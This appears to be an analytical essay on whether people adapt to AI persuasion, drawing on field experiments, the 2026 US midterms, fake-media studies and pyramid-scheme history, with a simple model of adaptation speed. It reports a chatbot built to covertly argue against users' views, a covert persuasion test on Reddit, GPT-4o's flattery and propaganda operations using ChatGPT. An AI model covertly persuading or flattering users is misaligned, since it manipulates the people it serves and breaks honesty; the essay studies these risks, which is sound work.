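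Binder compares a skilled persuader to a market maker, a dealer who helps buyers and sellers trade and keeps a small cut. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate learned what each senator wanted and arranged swaps. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades, and the senators who got better seats owed him favours. Many of them disliked and distrusted him, but they kept dealing with him because the deals were good. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find many more such deals.

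Suspicion and discernment offer little protection when an AI's offer is honest and benefits the customer. Suppose an assistant truthfully tells a man that he could save £300 a year by changing his energy supplier, and the supplier pays the assistant's maker £30 for each new customer. If he refuses on principle, he loses £300 and the maker loses £30, while a million other customers accept. Binder worries that such individually sensible bargains could give one AI or its owner a dangerous amount of power. Competing AIs might limit its share of the gains, though he doubts that the competition would stay even. Rules on what a company may do with that power would address the danger better than teaching customers to refuse good offers.

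### Falling back on familiar sources

People who lose faith in what they see online can turn to sources they already know instead of rejecting everything, as *Always Account for Adaptation* predicted. The best evidence is a field experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026, *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*). In early 2025, 17,199 readers, 94% of them subscribers, took one of two picture quizzes. In one, they had to pick which of two photographs an AI had made, and got only 28% of the answers right. In the other, they had to identify where real photographs had been taken, and got 88% right.

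The AI quiz raised readers' worry about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in every outlet and platform the researchers asked about, including the newspaper. The average fall in trust was small, at 0.05 standard deviations in the 2026 presentation of the results and 0.1 in Campante and colleagues' working paper. On a trust scale that ran up to 3, readers who took the other quiz gave the newspaper about 2.9 and Instagram less than 0.8. The AI quiz lowered the newspaper's rating by less than 1%, but Instagram's by about 6%.

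Readers trusted the newspaper slightly less, but they visited its site 2.5% more often over the next three days, and about a third fewer of them cancelled their subscriptions over five months.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, and AI fakes make every source less accurate, but a careful source can limit the damage. Suppose a newspaper gets 2 stories in 100 wrong and a social media feed gets 20 wrong, a difference of 18. If fakes add 2 errors to the newspaper and 20 to the feed, both deserve less trust than before, but the newspaper's advantage doubles to 36.

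This is a healthier response than blanket distrust, and it needs no skill at spotting fakes. However, nearly all of these readers already paid for a newspaper they trusted almost completely, and the extra visits after the quiz came from those who already read it a lot, not from light readers. The worry may also be short-lived, since a February 2026 follow-up survey of a different sample found no detectable effect on it.

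Familiar sources are not always reliable, either. A loyal viewer of a partisan channel who becomes wary of everything else will depend on that channel more. The same could happen to someone whose most familiar source is a chatbot. After failing a quiz about fake photographs, that person might subscribe to a newspaper or ask the chatbot which photographs are real.

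## Has AI persuasion failed to appear outside experiments because people adapted?

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, leading AI models persuaded people better than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but large effects of AI persuasion are hard to find in public life. Campaigns used AI in the 2026 US midterm elections, and propagandists working from Russia, China and Iran have used ChatGPT since at least 2024, yet there are no clear signs that either group changed many minds with it.

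AI persuasion could be missing outside experiments because people have learned to resist it, or because they never read what the AI wrote. A man who deletes a campaign's text message without opening it won't be persuaded by it, but he may be as easy to persuade as ever, and a chatbot he chooses to talk to could still change his mind.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The closest thing to a direct test is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each user's initial view of a certain economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

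Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 1,050 people, which makes a difference of 0.034 hard to tell from chance. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

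Whether the covert chatbot's users resisted it depends on how often the policy came up. If the average covers everyone in the group, as it normally does in such experiments, then

average effect = share of users who discussed the policy × average effect on those users

The two averages are compatible with very different answers.

| Share who discussed the policy | Effect on each of them (standard deviations) | Compared with the open conversation |
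|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 19% |
| 100% | 0.03 | 9% |

If a tenth of the users discussed the policy, the covert chatbot moved them about as much as the open conversation would have, and there is no resistance to explain. If a quarter did, the effect could have been just as large at first and then faded. In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and many of the covert conversations probably took place weeks before the final survey. If most users discussed the policy, something must have greatly weakened the chatbot's arguments, but that might have been the secrecy, since a persuader that hides its aim can't argue as directly. When Salvi and colleagues tested a shopping chatbot, hiding its intentions halved its effect.

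People who open a chatbot for recipes or help with emails have little reason to mention a particular economic policy, so one of the lower shares seems more likely. This is consistent with a University of Washington experiment in which, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, both Democrats and Republicans moved towards the slant of a politically biased model after a few exchanges. The researchers had chosen the topics, so they always came up.

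Kalla's third group is more direct evidence against learned resistance. These people had just spent eight weeks using a chatbot, and one open conversation still moved them by 21 points. Chen and colleagues had measured a similar average effect, 20.3 points, in August 2025 for a policy on college tuition. Regular chatbot use evidently doesn't make people immune to an AI's arguments. It might still make them a little harder to persuade, but the experiment couldn't test this because it had no group of newcomers for comparison. Using an ordinary chatbot also gives people little practice at noticing attempts to persuade them.

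The same design could also measure how much a covert conversation moves someone, by comparing only the users who raise the policy. Until the policy first comes up, users of the covert and ordinary chatbots have had the same experience, so those who raise it should be similar in both groups. If the effect shrank between a user's first such conversation and their fifth, that would be a sign that users were learning to resist.

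### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, according to Tadepalli. Republicans spent about 90% of that money and lost badly, and the campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements had not worked very well.

This has little bearing on the puzzle, because AI's advantage in experiments comes from conversations packed with information, whereas an AI-generated advertisement has room for only a few claims and viewers can't question it. A video made with AI can also fail for the same reasons as any other campaign video, and parties lose elections for reasons that no advertisement can fix.

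Campaign text messages more closely resemble the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that campaigns supply with approved material and instructions for engaging voters. Such a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used one. He calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that his campaign listened to them.

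One campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, according to Tadepalli, who cites the CBS report. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 longer exchanges. Even if the chatbot had raised support among those who replied by 21 points, as in Kalla's open conversation, it would have gained only about 360 supporters. A low response rate can therefore make even a very persuasive chatbot nearly useless. The response rate doesn't measure how persuadable the other 98.3% were. It also isn't evidence that voters were avoiding AI in particular, since they may ignore texts from human volunteers just as often.

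Tadepalli finds the polls more compelling. He reasons that if AI messages had changed minds, Republicans, who used them most, should have gained late support that the polls partly missed, and so done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

The polling error is weak evidence about any particular tactic. If advertisements changed people's answers in September, October's polls would already have included the effect. Polls can also be wrong for other reasons, such as pollsters misjudging who will vote. If AI advertisements won Republicans one point in the last few days, the polls would have underestimated Democrats by five points without them instead of four, but nobody could tell that from the four-point error. The error does count against AI having caused a late swing of many points, but few people would have expected advertisements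 to do that. A better test would compare similar districts with and without AI messages, much as researchers compared towns with and without Fox News.

### Propaganda accounts and fake videos

OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that use ChatGPT since 2024. The first covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the six-level Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli recounts that many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

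He also mentions that the watchdog group the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts posting in favor of letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but this is an impression, and people seldom say that an anonymous post persuaded them. The Breakout scores are firmer evidence, although they cover the models and operators of 2024. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are probably easier to catch.

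The best evidence on widely seen fakes comes from Britain. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) assessed 112 items, all possibly made or altered with AI, that the fact-checking charity Full Fact had examined between January 2025 and March 2026. People had seen these items tens of millions of times. The most common subject was politics, and many of the political items were fake videos of politicians announcing new fines or charges.

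The researchers judged that 46 items could cause or contribute to real harm and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so. They judged 24 of those 66 this way because too few people believed the claim, 19 because the topic was trivial, and 17 because the claim was only slightly inaccurate. In the rest, the people who believed the claim had no means or no motive to act on it.

The 24 claims that people mostly disbelieved come closest to showing adaptation, but the fakes may simply have been bad. Visible or audible glitches helped to expose 68 of the 112 items, including a picture of a soldier with three hands, which people could doubt without any experience of AI. Full Fact also chose which claims to check and tended to publish the clearer cases, so the most convincing fakes may be missing. Researchers would have to show fakes of equal quality to similar audiences in different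 years to find out whether people had learned anything.

Exposure, at least, is probably growing. Items with confirmed or suspected AI involvement made up 24% of Full Fact's checks in the study period, up from 8% a year earlier.

### What each explanation predicts

Learned resistance is one of at least six explanations for the weak effects of AI persuasion outside experiments. Another is that people ignore the messages they receive. A third is that they never receive the message, as when a user of Kalla's covert chatbot never brought up the policy.

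| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Little attention | Few people respond, but those who do move about as much as in experiments |
| Little exposure | Effects grow with the number of relevant conversations |
| Competing messages | Effects are larger on new subjects, or where the other side is silent |
| Unskilled use | Practised operators do much better than beginners with the same model |
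| Undetected success | Audits, leaks or confessions reveal campaigns that worked unnoticed |
| Learned resistance | Effects shrink with experience among people who do engage |

Lack of attention is the best-supported explanation. Besides the evidence from campaign texts, 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people outside the laboratory were willing to discuss politics with an AI. This explanation also predicts that AI can persuade people once it has their attention. In the covert Reddit test, whose tactics *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses, the AI already had an audience and did very well at persuading people who had not been paid to listen.

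Competing messages may also weaken AI persuasion, especially in elections. In an experiment described by Science News, supporters of Kamala Harris moved almost four points towards Donald Trump after talking to a chatbot that favoured him, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. The conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, a chatbot moved people roughly 10 points towards the candidate they had favoured less. Americans had heard about both candidates for years, so competing messages could explain their smaller shifts, but so could firmer party loyalty.

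Human campaigners also struggle to persuade voters. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite a 2017 review of 49 field experiments, in which Kalla and David Broockman found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. A wide gap between experiments and elections therefore existed before chatbots did, and it doesn't need an explanation specific to AI.

Unskilled use is a plausible explanation for the early influence operations and for small campaigns trying a new tool. It is also the least comforting explanation, because operators learn. Without waiting for a better model, a campaign could copy what worked in published experiments, such as telling the model to argue with facts.

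Successful covert campaigns are difficult to rule out, because outsiders can't report a campaign they haven't detected. But only small effects could go unnoticed. If AI had shifted public opinion in a country by ten points on some policy, polls would have shown the change even if nobody knew its cause.

The remaining explanation, learned resistance, is the only one of the six that predicts effects will shrink with experience among people who engage. A low reply rate or an unpopular fake doesn't test this, because most of the people targeted never engaged. The best evidence for it is still the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. The large effects in the newest experiments are evidence against it, because most participants had probably heard of or used chatbots by then and still changed their minds when they talked to one.

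A test of this prediction should cover a new subject in each conversation, because an effect can shrink when people have already heard the arguments. The people who are easiest to annoy may also drop out, which changes who is left. To account for this, researchers could randomly choose who gets the experience and keep track of everyone, including those who quit.

### Ignoring the message as a form of adaptation

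Learned resistance and lack of attention can overlap. A woman who deletes every text from an unknown number may do so because such texts wasted her time in the past. Her habit is an adaptation to unsolicited messages, and it also works against AI systems she has never encountered. This kind of carry-over is the most useful because it works however persuasive the message is.

People might also refuse AI messages on principle. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion requires participants to see the messages and doesn't examine whether people consider such outreach legitimate. An experiment that pays people to talk to a chatbot can't show whether people in a society are becoming less willing to talk to one.

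If the habit is learned, reply rates should fall from one campaign to the next, and they should fall most among people who have received many such messages. A single reply rate of 1.7% can't show whether this is happening, but campaigns have records that could. Campaigns could also send AI and human texts to randomly chosen voters and compare the replies.

People protected in this way are safer from strangers but no better at judging arguments, like listeners who switch off a misleading radio station.

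### Will attention remain the bottleneck?

Simon thinks attention is harder to win than agreement, and that changing a view someone already holds is harder still. He expects such bottlenecks to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, "for good and ill", so they would also limit helpful uses, such as a chatbot that could talk people out of smoking.

Tadepalli makes a similar argument based on how the experiments are designed. He argues that participants volunteer for long, dense conversations, trust the AI by default, and may not hold their views very strongly if they are willing to take part. A doorstep canvasser, by contrast, has little time to speak before the door closes. He limits his claim to direct political and social media persuasion, excluding cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. His point about weakly held views is the most doubtful, since people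 with strong views may also join a study for the money.

Linch looks at much the same facts as Simon but takes the weak effects as a sign that AI isn't yet very good at persuasion. They disagree partly about words, because Linch defines persuasion so broadly that a system nobody listens to is a poor persuader. But the disagreement also affects what to expect from better models. They may learn to hold people's attention if doing so is a skill, but they may not get past a limit on attention that is set by something outside the model.

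All three arguments can explain the weak effects even if nobody has learned to resist. They are most convincing when applied to persuaders who approach people uninvited.

The main counterargument is that people increasingly go to the AI themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about an election has already given it the attention that a canvasser struggles to get. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a research centre at Princeton, describes an audit in the last days before the midterms. In five states, 160 ChatGPT users put the same questions about candidates and voting to their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off. The answers depended on who was asking. The audit didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's vote, but it concerns a kind of influence that reply rates don't measure.

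Campaigns are paying attention to chatbots. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to stand for office, says that candidates have an "immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines leads a team that built a system for this purpose, and so has a reason to think so. Still, voters' habit of deleting campaign texts won't protect them from a campaign that can influence a chatbot's answers.

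Kalla's experiment weakens this reply. Participants used a chatbot week after week and chose what to discuss, and the version that covertly tried to persuade them had very little effect. A chatbot can have a user's attention without the user raising the subject it is meant to persuade them about. It could raise the subject itself, but users would then be more likely to notice, as they noticed GPT-4o's flattery. The risk is probably greater just before an election, when more people ask about politics of their own accord.

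Even a one-point effect could matter. If a chatbot had 20 million users who disagreed with its developer about a policy, moving them by one percentage point would change 200,000 minds, the same number as the votes DellaVigna and Kaplan attribute to Fox News in 2000. This is a rough upper figure, not a forecast, because Kalla's one-point estimate might be due to chance and an opinion about one policy is not a vote. But a developer could repeat the attempt on many subjects at almost no cost, and an effect of that size would be too small for users to notice or for most polls to detect.

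## How do the speeds of adaptation and AI improvement compare?

A habit of deleting unsolicited texts works against every new AI model, but other kinds of resistance can go out of date when persuaders change their approach. Whether people keep up depends on how often persuaders adopt a new technique, how long people take to learn to resist it, and the carry-over, which is the share of resistance learned against one technique that also protects against the next.

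### An illustrative model

The following model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these quantities for AI persuasion. Suppose that persuaders replace their technique every T years, and that a share g of people can resist each new technique from the start, thanks to what they learned from the last one. The rest learn at a constant rate, so s years after the technique arrives, the share of people still unprotected is

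(1 − g) × e^(−s/t)

where t is the time constant, the time in which 63% of those who started out unprotected learn to resist. The average unprotected share over the T years is then

(1 − g) × (t/T) × (1 − e^(−T/t))

Suppose t is two years and resistance to one technique doesn't carry over to the next. If a technique lasts ten years, 20% of people are unprotected on average, because most learn to resist it early on. If it lasts six months, the average is 88%, because the next technique arrives before most people have learned to resist the current one.

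Resistance that carries over from earlier techniques can matter as much as the speed of learning. If half the population can resist each new technique from the start, the 88% falls to 44%. Without carry-over, people would have to learn almost eight times as fast to get the same result, with a time constant of three months instead of two years.

The 44% is optimistic, though, because it assumes that half of people start out protected however little they learned about the previous technique. In six months, only 22% of people learn to resist it. If half of that resistance carries over, only 11% start out protected against the next technique. Protection builds up somewhat over several techniques, and the average unprotected share settles at

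(1 − g) / (1 − g × e^(−T/t)) × (t/T) × (1 − e^(−T/t))

which is 72% in this case. The table gives the average unprotected share for three lifetimes of a technique, all with a time constant of two years.

| How long a technique lasts | No carry-over | Half of people start out protected | Half of learned resistance carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 years | 63% | 32% | 39% |
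| 6 months | 88% | 44% | 72% |

The version of carry-over we use makes no difference when persuasion techniques last for years, and people have little resistance to carry over when techniques change quickly.

Real persuaders would not switch techniques on a fixed schedule, since they have no reason to drop one that still works. Suppose they switch whenever a third of people have learned to resist, and resistance to one technique gives no protection against the next. The average unprotected share is then 82%, whether people take a month or ten years to reach that point. Faster learning doesn't lower this average, but it forces persuaders to find new techniques more often, which may be expensive. If resistance does carry over, it helps however fast people learn, because it weakens each new technique from the first day.

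The model also leaves out how many people encounter a technique and how strong the technique is. A technique that reaches 2% of people, none of them protected, affects as many people as a technique that reaches 10%, four-fifths of them protected. If each new technique is much stronger than the last, the number of people persuaded can grow even as the unprotected share falls, unless persuasion reaches a ceiling. The model doesn't account for forgetting either, although the protection from inoculation seems to fade within weeks.

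### Albania's pyramid schemes

Pyramid schemes are a useful comparison because fraudsters have used the same basic technique for at least a century. A pyramid scheme pays early investors high returns out of later investors' money, and collapses when too little new money comes in. In 1996, much of Albania's population, which had never seen a pyramid scheme, put its savings into several at once.

*The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (Jarvis, 2000) describes how the schemes spread. Communist rule had left most Albanians unfamiliar with markets, and they distrusted the state banks, which could take more than two weeks to complete a payment. Several companies borrowed from the public at 4–5% a month until the end of 1995, then raised their rates to 6% and 8%. In 1996, two new schemes, Xhafferi and Populli, attracted over a million depositors within a few months, in a country of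 3.5 million people. By November, Xhafferi was offering to triple depositors' money in three months. Farmers sold their livestock to invest, and others sold their homes.

Many depositors had checked whether the offer made sense and found an explanation that satisfied them. Some believed the government backed the companies, and the prime minister did accept a medal from the largest one. Others assumed smuggling profits would pay for the returns.

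Warnings came late and had little effect. The governor of the central bank wrote to the government about the schemes every month from the beginning of 1996, but the finance minister did not warn the public until October, after pressure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The press and public were mostly hostile and accused the IMF of trying to close Albania's most successful firms. On 19 November, visiting IMF staff repeated the warning at a press conference. The same day, a scheme called Sude failed to pay its depositors. People started to listen only then, and new deposits stopped.

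Jarvis worked for the IMF, so he may have had an interest in making its warnings look good. But he reports that the IMF had long regarded Albania's informal lenders as benign, and that outside observers did not understand the large companies until mid-1996.

Once Sude defaulted, people quickly lost confidence in all the borrowing companies, including those that owned supermarkets and other real businesses. Four companies cut their rates to 5% a month to look more reliable, but depositors did not return. However, the collapse of large pyramid schemes in Romania and Russia earlier in the decade had not kept Albanians from investing.

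Albanians also learned the lesson too late to save their money. The schemes' liabilities had reached almost half of the country's GDP. When the remaining companies stopped paying in early 1997, riots spread, the government fell and about 2,000 people died in the violence.

A financial default is public and hard to explain away, so people across a whole country can learn from it in a few days. AI persuasion may never produce such a visible failure, because when opinions change gradually, there is no set date on which the problem would become obvious.

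### The return of MMM

Russia provides a test of how long such a lesson lasts. Sergei Mavrodi's company MMM took money from an estimated 10 to 15 million people before it shut down in August 1994 (Nielsen, 2012, *One Year Later, Mavrodi's MMM-2011 Is Nobody's Problem*). The sociologist Radaev (2002) wrote in *Уроки «финансовых пирамид»* that this experience would protect Russians from repeating such mistakes, and that fraudsters could no longer reach the scale of the mid-1990s. He also warned that the internet offered huge opportunities for new deceptions, and that people in a crowd can disregard what they have learned.

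Mavrodi launched a new pyramid scheme, MMM-2011, in January 2011, after serving four and a half years for fraud. He kept the old name, promised at least 20% a month and told reporters that the scheme paid earlier investors with later investors' money. His advertisements carried a warning that pyramids were "dangerous for your financial health", according to Taipei Times' *Top Russian fraudster pushes new scam* (2012).

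This time, officials warned the public almost at once. Ten days after the launch, the competition regulator blacklisted MMM-2011, citing a study that found at most 15% of investors would make money (Narizhnaya, 2011, *Blacklisted, Mavrodi Is Defiant*). It sent its findings to the Interior Ministry on 3 February (ФАС России, 2011). But a year later, Nielsen found that several federal agencies had done little and now considered the scheme someone else's responsibility. MMM-2011 closed in June 2012, about 17 months after it began. By then, Mavrodi was promoting MMM-2012 (The Moscow Times, 2012, *Mavrodi Closes MMM-2011*).

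Nobody knows how many people joined. Mavrodi told Nielsen he had 15 million investors, and Expatica's *Back from oblivion, top Russian fraudster pushes new scam* reports a claim of 35 million across several countries. Russia's financial ombudsman believed there were only thousands, because otherwise he would have been flooded with complaints. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since investors have little reason to complain while a pyramid is still paying. People had remembered the lesson of 1994 very well if the ombudsman was right, but had mostly forgotten it if Mavrodi's figures were even roughly right.

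One woman interviewed in the street by Expatica refused to invest because "we already got burnt once". But knowing how a technique works does not protect people who think they can profit from it. An investor told Expatica that he had not fully trusted Mavrodi and knew the scheme could crash, but had accepted the risk. Jarvis describes the same attitude as a normal stage of a pyramid scheme's growth, when sceptics join because they expect to get out in time.

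*Устойчивость феномена финансовой пирамиды* (Ryzhkova and Kashapova, 2022) studied Finiko, a later Russian pyramid scheme that collapsed in 2021. Of 167 victims surveyed by telephone, 90% had joined after the authorities opened a criminal case against it. For 91%, the main source of information was friends, relatives and colleagues, so word of mouth had spread the scheme more effectively than the warning that the criminal case provided.

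In the same survey, 92% of the victims had never been in a pyramid before, but this is only weak evidence that experience protects people, because most Russians had never been in one either. The survey also found that 69% of the victims were aged 30 to 49, and the oldest of that group were about 22 when the first MMM collapsed. A country can lose its resistance because a new generation grows up, even if nobody forgets anything. In separate figures from Russia's compensation fund for defrauded investors, 29% of depositors had put money into pyramids at least twice, so experience doesn't always protect people.

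General awareness is a poor substitute for either kind of learning. Ryzhkova and Kashapova cite a poll in which 95.6% of Russians had heard of financial pyramids. In the United States, where Charles Ponzi ran his famous scheme in 1919–20, the FINRA Foundation's *Confident You Can Detect Fraud* (2026) reports that 63% of consumers said they would invest in an opportunity that promised steady, guaranteed, risk-free and very high returns. People may be more careful with real money than in a survey, but 63% seems high a century after Ponzi's scheme.

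Mavrodi's organisation, MMM, also reached people who had never learned the lesson. It later spread to Latin America, Africa and Asia, according to Quartz's *Russian Ponzi mastermind Sergei Mavrodi is dead*.

When people do remember a financial disaster, they may become generally suspicious rather than more discerning. Research described on the economics site VoxEU found that living through a banking crisis lowers people's trust in banks, and that a severe crisis early in life can affect their beliefs permanently. Such suspicion can do harm. Distrust of banks was one reason Albanians were looking for somewhere else to put their money.

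### How fast does culture change?

Population adaptation is a form of cultural change, so measured rates of cultural change might show how quickly populations can adapt. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals with 573 rates of change in the dimensions of archaeological objects, such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of cooking pots and the diameter of clay pipe stems.

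| Interval | Typical change in human objects | Typical change in animal bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | About 1% | About 1% |
| 1 year | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% |

Culture changes faster than bodies do, especially over long periods. But measured rates of change fall as the period studied gets longer. An arrowhead that grew by 2.2% every year for a thousand years would end up billions of times its original length, whereas the typical change over that time is 42%. Rates fall because changes in opposite directions cancel out and because an arrowhead has to remain usable.

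We can't use these rates to estimate the time constant in the model, because the thickness of a pot has no known relation to how easily people believe an argument. Perreault says it is unclear whether his results extend to social norms or institutions. He also thinks the archaeological record misses some rapid changes, since a population that suddenly changed its pottery can look just like a new population moving in. Modern technology may change much faster. Leroi, a researcher whose team made a similar comparison without data on computers or mobile phones, says in Inside Science that computers would almost certainly turn out to be evolving very fast.

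Rates of change tend to be higher when measured over shorter intervals. Researchers have measured AI progress over months or a few years, and the influence of some media over decades, so comparing the two directly can make AI look faster than it is. The correction may be small for AI capabilities, which have rarely gone backwards, but a comparison between an 18-month trend and a 20-year one should still include it.

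### The timescales side by side

The table brings together timescales from this section and earlier ones. The last two rows concern AI progress.

| Process | Dates | Measure | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users expose GPT-4o's flattery | April 2025 | About 5 days from release to reversal | OpenAI withdrew the update, and users may be as easy to flatter as before |
| Albanians stop paying into pyramids | 1996 | Less than a year from the first rush of deposits | Much of the money was already lost |
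| Researchers identify "delve" as a sign of AI writing | 2022–24 | About 16 months | The word soon became less common |
| The EU requires chatbots to identify themselves | 2022–26 | More than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release | An AI label did not reduce persuasion in the British experiment |
| Russians meet MMM again | 1994–2011 | 17 years from collapse to revival | Nobody knows how many joined |
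| Fox News viewers learn to discount its slant | 2000–20 | No fall in its effect on votes | The audience and the coverage also changed |
| GPT-4o becomes more persuasive | August 2024–March 2025 | 3.5 points in seven months | One pair of versions from one company |
| AI systems handle longer software tasks | Recent trend to November 2026 | Time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months | Measures software work, not persuasion |

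The decline in responses to online advertising belongs somewhere in the middle. The first web banners appeared in 1994, and within years people were clicking on banners far less often, though many may simply have stopped noticing them.

These examples range from adaptation in five days to no visible adaptation in twenty years, and the model's answer depends on which speed applies. If each technique lasts six months and no protection carries over to the next, an average of 8% of people are unprotected when the time constant is two weeks, and 99% when it is twenty years.

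In the two quickest cases, the failure was obvious to many people at the same time. Albanians saw a company stop paying, and ChatGPT users saw screenshots of absurd praise. In the slower cases, the failure was harder to see or the rules took time to agree on. How quickly people adapt to AI persuasion may therefore depend more on whether they see clear, public evidence that it misled them than on how quickly they learn.

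### A new model is not always a new technique

T in the model is the lifetime of a persuasion technique, which can be much longer than the lifetime of an AI model. Companies replace their AI models every few months, but newer and older ones alike seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. Someone who has learned from one AI model to ask what a long list of facts leaves out would probably be just as well prepared for the next. A better AI model that uses familiar arguments may persuade more of the people who have not learned to resist, without undoing what the others have learned.

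Conversely, people can apply a new technique to an old model. For example, instructions to play a character made GPT-4.5 harder to recognise in the Turing test, so anyone who had learned its usual style would have immediately lost that advantage.

An old technique can work again under a new name. Bank of Russia's *Artificial intelligence, cryptocurrencies, and online fraud* (2026) reports that organisers of financial pyramids often relaunched the same scheme under different names in 2025, in some cases more than 300 times, and used artificial intelligence as a lure for younger people. A victim who learns to refuse any guaranteed high return can recognise all of these relaunches, which he could not do if he had learned only to avoid a particular company, such as MMM.

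Whether a defence carries over to new models therefore depends on what people learn as well as on what persuaders change. Watching for the word "delve" stops helping once models no longer use it, but readers can keep checking important claims against a second source whatever the model. General advice to check sources carries over easily, though it may not help anyone recognise a particular trick. In its crudest form, "don't trust AI", it also leads people to reject honest information.

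### What could alter the race

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that ideas and fashions will probably change much faster as AI systems write and pass on more of what people read, and that attention-grabbing ideas could increasingly outcompete true ones. But warnings can spread faster too. In the illustrative model, the average unprotected share depends only on the carry-over and the ratio of T to t, so if AI doubled both the speed at which new techniques arrive and the speed at which people learn about them, the average would not change.

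Forethought argues that people and institutions do adapt to new forms of deception, but only "at human speed", while AI will change what people read and hear much faster. Things could then become far worse before adaptation starts to work. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it is strongest for adaptation that requires people to learn from their own experience.

Some defences already work faster than that. An email provider can retrain its spam filter on newly reported messages and protect all its users at once. Bank of Russia (2025) reports that the number of pyramid schemes in the first half of 2025 was 1.4 times the figure a year earlier, but that it detected them much sooner and they did not last as long. Faster detection may have contributed to the increase, because organisers who lose a website sooner have to open another one sooner. This resembles the case in the model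 where persuaders switch as soon as people learn. Quick detection can still reduce the damage if each scheme reaches fewer victims before it closes, but the number of schemes closed does not show whether this has happened.

Forethought describes a defence that might not need to be especially fast. If browsers traced where each claim came from and highlighted manipulative language, politicians would respond with subtler wording. But they would find the origin of a claim hard to fake, so people would still be better off. In the model's terms, this defence has high carry-over, because a record of origin remains useful however persuasive the text becomes. It would protect people less against a chatbot that misleads them with accurate facts from genuine sources.

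A ceiling on persuasion would also give people time. Forethought points out that people are not infinitely suggestible and can often check a belief against reality or against what other communities say, though AI could make those checks harder. If persuaders ran out of effective new techniques, T would grow, and even slow learners would eventually catch up. Slow adaptation may be enough for single conversations about policy, where a ceiling seems likely. But persuasion by an adviser consulted every day for years could keep improving for longer than people take to learn to resist it.

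The most dangerous case is a very rapid rise in capability that brings new techniques rather than better versions of old ones. Suppose techniques changed every month, people learned to resist them with a time constant of two years, and half of that resistance carried over to each new technique. On average, 94% of people would be unprotected. Learning from mistakes would hardly help, because most mistakes would involve techniques that persuaders had already abandoned. People would depend on protections already in place, such as records of where content came from, limits on what AI advisers may do, and a habit of confirming important claims elsewhere.

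Averages matter less when a decision is irreversible. If a new technique arrives six months before a referendum and resistance to earlier techniques doesn't carry over, 78% of people are still unprotected on the day of the vote, even if nearly all of them learn to resist it within ten years. Albanians learned faster, and stopped depositing money almost as soon as the first pyramid scheme defaulted, but their government still fell less than four months later.
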